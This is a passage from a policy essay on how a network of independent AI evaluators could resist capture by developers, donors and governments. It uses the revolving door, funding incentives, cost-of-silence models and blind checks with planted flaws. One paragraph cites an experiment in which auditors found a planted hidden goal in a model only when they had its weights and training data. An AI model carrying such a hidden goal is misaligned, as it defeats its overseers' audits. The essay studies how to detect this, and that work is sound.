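Legislatures have a stronger claim than donors to withdraw money, since voters can remove legislators. Someone who thinks the network has become wasteful or hostile to useful technology should be able to campaign against its levy and win. But the network can reasonably ask for a delay. A law could require two votes a year apart to abolish the levy, or let the levy continue for a year after repeal. A later legislature could remove these protections, but it would have to do so openly.

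### When a member closes anyway

Some members will fail whatever the network does, and what they know can disappear quickly. After the OTA closed, others kept its reports available online, but its staff scattered and Congress lost a team that knew how to produce them. When an AI evaluator closes, its prompts, transcripts and marking rules can be lost too, and without them nobody can repeat its tests on a new model.

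A **succession agreement** names another member to take these over. The Tanzanian group could keep an up-to-date copy of its tests in the network's archive, and the South African language group could agree to offer the Tanzanian group's four staff a year's work if that group closed. The network would pay their salaries from the reserve. Staff can refuse, and some would rather work for a developer at several times the pay.

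Confidential material is harder to pass on. A developer that let the Tanzanians read its transcripts may not have agreed to let anyone else read them, and it may prefer that the evidence be lost. Each access agreement should therefore name a successor from the start, or let the network's archive hold the evidence under the same security rules. The members would also have to maintain the archive and check that the tests still ran, routine work that few donors want to fund.

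The successor may also change what it inherits. If the Kenyan institute took over the Tanzanian group, it would control all the network's Kiswahili testing, and it might quietly drop the slang prompts that had contradicted its own 4% figure. The successor should be a member that doesn't test the same thing, and it should keep the inherited tests separate for at least two years while the network looks for a new independent group to take them over. The Tanzanian group's staff would probably prefer to work for the Kenyans, though, who share their language and are much closer.

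## Preventing capture of the members and of the network

A developer that disliked the Tanzanian group's slang prompts could hire the person who wrote them. The group would keep its name, its grant and its place in the network, but its next report would probably be milder. This is one form of capture, which is a lasting shift in an evaluator's questions, methods or findings towards the interests of a developer, funder, government or faction. Capture is harder to notice than the loss of a grant, because the evaluator keeps publishing and often nobody has broken a rule.

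### Jobs and friendships

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Koivula and Tlaie, writing for Tech Policy Press, compare this to regulators who take jobs at companies they used to oversee. They add that people who leave a developer to become evaluators may still own shares in it, because AI companies often make staff wait before selling.

Credit rating agencies provide some evidence that the prospect of a future job can bias evaluators. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more generously than other agencies did, but they didn't inflate their ratings of other companies. An AI evaluator's judgement of a model is probably easier to bias than a credit rating, since it often doesn't include a number that anyone can compare.

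Existing rules don't address many of the ways evaluators can be captured. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, because its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He imagines a man who starts an AI company with his sister and persuades their father to invest. The man then gives his sister his shares and leaves to found an evaluator, with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, but job offers and family investments are common.

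Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff are harder to regulate than employment ties. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that it shared an office building with some AI company staff, and that some people working on the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and other evaluators may have similar undisclosed ties.

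In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces such ties across the forum, which now has twelve members. The co-founder of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropic fund. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, so evaluators have ties to one another as well as to developers. Bak-Coleman used AI to help draw his map of these connections and asks readers to report errors. The map shows that people move within a small field, but it doesn't compare the findings of evaluators with many ties to those of evaluators with few.

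The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the civil liberties group that warned of "cultural or social entanglement", is one of the forum members that Bak-Coleman considers an exception. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it, used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, so a ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude one of the people warning about capture.

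### Methods, access and donors

An evaluator that relies on a developer's models and computers may avoid certain findings without anyone asking it to. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* attributes this idea, known as structural capture, to the researcher Meredith Whittaker. METR and Redwood acknowledged a similar pressure in the Hugging Face investigation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that contracts add to the problem.

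It would be better for an evaluator to publish its estimate of the danger and a separate grade for access than to give a bad score to any developer that refuses access. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* explains why penalizing refusals through the score is awkward. If the evaluator gives its best guess instead, a developer with something to hide does better by hiding it. But if refusals lower the score, the score no longer reflects the evaluator's real estimate, and the developer can tell its staff that the evaluator doesn't know what it is talking about.

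Regular cooperation with developers can also change how evaluators see their job. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that many people do evaluations because they see the work as entirely cooperative, but that this is true only until a result requires something the developer won't like. Cooperation gives evaluators access, but it becomes capture when they start choosing tests based on how well the developer will receive the results.

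Donors can also shift which questions an evaluator asks. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if investors in BP and Shell funded charities that funded the oil industry's inspectors. The funding structure is similar, but the motives are less so, because many donors to AI safety want evaluators to find dangers, even if they also own shares that would fall when a danger came to light. Donors are more likely to influence which subjects evaluators choose. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a CDT paper from September notes that the industry's own proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. If donors and developers both prefer work on catastrophic risk, an evaluator can satisfy them without ever testing a hiring tool for harms to civil rights.

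### When a government changes its evaluator's mandate

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and gave it the added job of resisting what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* repeats a claim by industry sources that the reorganisation had "sidelined" the centre. The centre has since been renamed CAISSI.

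A change in an institute's mandate is not in itself evidence of capture, because elected governments are entitled to change what their agencies work on. A minister may move money from studying bias to studying bioweapons, and an institute that ignored the instruction would be accountable to no one. The network should ask who gave the instruction, whether the public can read it, whether it concerns the questions the institute studies or the findings it reports, and whether it treats all developers alike.

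The British change does fairly well by these standards. The government announced it openly and changed what the institute studies, not its results. Some suspicion is reasonable, because on the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A government that hopes for investment and technology from a developer has reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

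The American change was also public, but less even-handed, since CAISI's published tests check for Chinese propaganda but not American propaganda. A democratic mandate can justify studying foreign propaganda first, but a one-sided test is still not a fair comparison.

A more recent case fails on openness. An executive order called for a framework covering the most advanced models. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the White House said it had finished the framework but didn't disclose its contents or who had reviewed it. CDT and other groups asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). There are good reasons to keep individual test questions about weapons secret, but voters can't approve or reject a standard they can't read, so it is hard to call this democratic direction.

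Some instructions fall between setting an institute's questions and dictating its findings. Abdu and Jacobs argue that measures of qualities such as safety and fairness sound technical but are poorly defined and rest on political assumptions. A ministry could tell an institute to count a refusal to discuss an election as "bias" instead of "caution", which would change the model's score even though the transcripts stayed the same. A government member should therefore publish its definitions and rescore some old results whenever it changes those definitions.

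A pluralist network can limit the damage when a government changes its institute's mandate, though it can't overrule the government. If a government institute has to drop its work on bias, it could hand its tests to the Brazilian trade union institute, which would continue the work. Voters would get the policy they chose, and bias would still be evaluated. If a government orders its institute to alter a finding, the network should stop assigning work to that institute until the original finding is published.

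This safeguard would be weaker if one government body licensed all the other evaluators. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI license most evaluators of frontier models, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A commerce secretary who changed CAISI's priorities could then influence even evaluators that take no government money.

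### What it costs to silence an evaluator

A model of media capture that the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat published in 2006 helps explain why having many outlets offers some protection. In the model, news outlets have proof that the government has done something wrong, and the government can pay each of them to keep quiet. If all the others keep quiet, an outlet that prints the story gets the whole audience to itself. The government therefore has to pay each outlet what an exclusive would be worth, however small the outlet's usual share of the audience, so the total cost rises with the number of outlets.

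Let *n* be the number of outlets, *a* the value of an exclusive and *r* the value of silence to the government. Secret payments are also wasteful, so suppose it costs the government *τ* dollars to get one dollar's worth of benefit to an outlet. The government can afford silence only if:

*nτa* ≤ *r*

Suppose keeping a dangerous flaw quiet is worth $40 million to an AI developer, and silencing each evaluator costs it $10 million. Silencing three evaluators would cost $30 million, so the developer would profit. Silencing five would cost $50 million, more than the silence is worth. But the number of evaluators can be misleading.

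| Arrangement | What the developer must buy | Cost ($ million) | Worth buying at 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent evaluators | All three | 30 | Yes |
| Five independent evaluators | All five | 50 | No |
| Five, but one funder can silence three of them for 10 | The funder and the other two | 30 | Yes |
| Five, but the regulator acts only on three alarms | Any three | 30 | Yes |
| Five that can publish only through the secretariat | The secretariat | 10 | Yes |

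A shared funder lowers the price of buying the evaluators' silence to what it was with three evaluators. Measuring the effective number of funders would partly reveal this problem. Requiring three alarms before the regulator acts lowers the price to the same level.

In the 1990s Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept records of the bribes. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that a typical channel owner got about a hundred times as much as a politician. Montesinos didn't bribe Canal N, a small cable channel. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and President Fujimori lost office about two months later.

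Besley and Prat assume that every outlet with the story can prove it, that one report is enough to inform the public, and that outlets want money. AI evaluation differs in ways that mostly make silence cheaper to buy. An evaluator that publishes bad news may gain some attention but lose its access, so it might stay silent for $2 million instead of $10 million. The network would then need 21 evaluators to make buying their silence too expensive, in a field that has only a few dozen. Guaranteeing members' access and income, so that they have less to lose by publishing, would be easier than finding 16 more evaluators.

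A developer can also withhold the evidence from everyone, which costs it almost nothing. One evaluator's report rarely settles the matter as a video of a bribe does. But some evaluators care too much about their cause to sell their silence at any price. One such member could defeat the scheme if it had seen the evidence and the public believed it.

### Choosing researchers instead of corrupting them

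Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, two philosophers of science, showed in 2017 that a company can bias a field without corrupting any scientists. In their model, scientists test a company's product with different methods, some of which tend to favour the product. The scientists are honest and stick to the methods they believe in. The company funds those whose methods already favour its product. With more money, these scientists run more studies and become more prominent, and newcomers learn their methods from the most productive scientists.

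Holman and Bruner drew on the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the 1970s and 1980s, some researchers judged these drugs by whether they suppressed extra heartbeats, which was quicker than counting deaths. The drug industry backed this research. When a large trial counted deaths among heart attack survivors, patients taking either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those taking a placebo.

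The same process could happen in AI evaluation. Suppose 30 out of 100 evaluators use a gentle test that rarely finds deception, and 70 use a harsher one. A developer gives the gentle testers free computing and early access, so each of them publishes three times as many reports as a harsh tester. The gentle testers now write 56% of the reports. If the next generation of evaluators chooses its methods in proportion to what it reads, 56% will use the gentle test. If the developer continues, the share rises to 79% in the following generation and 92% in the one after that, even though no evaluator has changed their mind or hidden a result.

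Independent funding doesn't necessarily remove this bias. Holman and Bruner found that it could make the bias worse if funders rewarded productivity, because the company had already made its favourites more productive. A pooled fund that allocated money by publication record alone would give the gentle testers 56% of it in the first round, although they were 30% of the field.

The model assumes that scientists keep the same methods and that newcomers copy those who succeed. In AI, tests go out of date quickly, so an evaluator can't use the same one for a whole career. Donors who worry about AI may also fund harsher tests and push the field in the opposite direction. But AI evaluation is a small, young field, so a few well-supported groups could set its methods in a year or two. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the evaluators that assess them. That makes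 selection possible, but no study has shown that it is changing the field's methods.

The best defence against capture is to judge methods by what they detect. The network could also reserve part of the pooled fund for methods that few members use, and record gifts of computing and early access as well as money.

### Job-change limits and rotation

The evidence from credit ratings supports narrow limits on job changes. Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired were, on average, more accurate than their colleagues, perhaps because good work attracted the banks. Barring evaluators from later jobs anywhere in the industry could discourage able people from becoming evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise calls it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with a past connection to a developer.

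A reasonable rule would require evaluators to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin and to stop evaluating that developer. Anyone who led an evaluation would also agree not to join the developer they evaluated for a year afterward. That agreement might be hard to enforce, because California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from changing jobs. The network could instead pay people to wait. Paying three specialists $300,000 each would cost $900,000 a year, less than 1% of the $100 million budget in the earlier example.

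When a developer hires someone who recently evaluated it, another member of the network would repeat the most important parts of the evaluation. This doesn't stop anyone from changing jobs, and it makes a corrupt favour less valuable. It is modelled on the American rule that a credit rating agency must review an analyst's recent work when the analyst joins a company the agency rated. That rule is a better model than the American one for financial auditors, under which an audit firm generally can't audit a company for a year after the company hires someone from the audit team as its finance chief. If the network copied the auditor rule, a developer could get rid of its harshest evaluator by hiring one of its staff.

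Rotating evaluators uses up working time, because each newcomer has to learn a developer's systems. If this takes two months, an evaluator who rotates every six months spends a third of the time learning. With two-year assignments, the share falls to 8%. American audit rules limit this loss by making the lead partner step aside after five years but letting the firm stay. The network could likewise rotate individual evaluators and change the whole organisation less often, though neither kind of rotation would help if the replacement came from the same circle of friends.

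### Peer review and published ties

Reviewers from the same circle may not notice a captured method because they use it too. The network should therefore draw reviewers by lot from other types of member. Someone from the Brazilian trade union institute might ask the American security laboratory why it tested only attacks on large companies, a question another security specialist might not think of. That reviewer couldn't check the technical work, so a specialist would also need to review the report. Two members should not review each other, because they might agree to be lenient.

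Every report should list the evaluators' recent jobs and pending offers with developers, any offices they share, and their close relationships with developers' staff. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, METR asks its staff to write down the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. This test is useful, but it would be better to put the question to real outsiders, because people tend to think well of their own friends.

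Staff may forget to declare a tie or prefer not to. When the Revolving Door Project looked for senior Biden administration officials now working in the AI industry, it checked their work histories against professional biographies and government records. The network could check declarations the same way. It should also publish how many evaluators didn't move to a developer, because a list of those who did doesn't show how common such moves are.

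Disclosing a conflict of interest can do harm. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The network should therefore act on the ties it publishes, for example by appointing a second evaluator or a different lead author.

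### Blind checks with planted flaws

Planted flaws can test a member's independence as well as its skill. The network could put similar flaws into several models and tell a member that half of the models came from a developer it depends on and half from one it has no ties to. A captured member would find fewer flaws in the models it believed came from the developer it depends on.

Detecting favouritism this way requires many flaws. If a member finds 12 out of 20 in the strangers' models and 8 out of 20 in the patron's, the difference could easily be luck. A gap of 60 out of 100 against 40 out of 100 would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries. Few members could work through 200 flaws, so the network would have to combine results from several members, and it might then detect favouritism without learning who is responsible.

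The results also depend on how much access evaluators have. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. Members in a blind check therefore need the same access to both sets of models. Evaluators may also recognise a real developer's model from its style. Using freely downloadable models with altered names would make this less likely, but those models might not resemble the developer's best systems.

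The main limitation of a blind check is that it tests only how a member handles the questions it is given. An evaluator could find every planted flaw and still have stopped studying the subjects its patron dislikes. To catch this, the network could publish the questions each member has studied over several years, alongside the dates of its grants, access agreements and changes of leadership.

### Limits on the secretariat

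The secretariat is the easiest part of the network to capture if every report has to go through it. Members should therefore be able to publish on their own websites on a date fixed before the evaluation starts, whether or not the secretariat is ready. Since the secretariat also has no power to edit findings, a developer would gain little by capturing it.

The network's central staff could still pressure members quietly, for example by saying that a developer is "nervous" about a certain question. They should keep a public log of their contacts with developers, funders and governments, with a short delay for anything confidential. The director should serve one fixed term, so that nobody can offer a second in exchange for favours, and should follow the same rules on changing jobs as a lead evaluator. Shifting so much work from the central staff to members will make the network slower and less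 tidy, and will affect small members most.

### Factions that don't hide

Members of a pluralist network have declared values, so they may fight for control of it. A faction could recruit allies, demand a fixed share of the fund, and treat every admission as a gain or loss for its side. Chamber voting makes it harder for a faction to win votes just by having more members, but factions can still trade favours. For example, the weapons specialists might ignore a poor report on censorship if the free-expression group ignores a poor one on weapons.

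The US Federal Election Commission is built around rival parties. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most important decisions need four votes. Neither party can use it alone against the other, but critics have long complained that it deadlocks in serious cases. A network of evaluators would suffer less from deadlock because its members don't need a majority to publish. It would still need a rule that keeps last year's budget and admission criteria in force if the board can't agree.

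Strong convictions can also tempt an evaluator to favor evidence that supports them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* suggests that sharing information that makes people take AI risk seriously may be more cooperative than sharing unbiased information, though it concedes that this reasoning isn't a solid basis for decisions. A member that acted on it would soon be useless to anyone who didn't already agree. Sealed plans and a duty to publish every planned result would make this selection visible.

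Kalkar and colleagues are right to fear ideological capture, but a supposedly neutral body can have a faction too. If everyone in it shares the same assumptions, nobody will recognize those assumptions as a faction's views. Members with openly opposed views at least have a motive to examine each other's work, but only if they really disagree. Bak-Coleman describes claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank" claims, while many of today's evaluators exist because their founders take that danger seriously. The network should include members who agree with him and let them review the tests for catastrophic risk.
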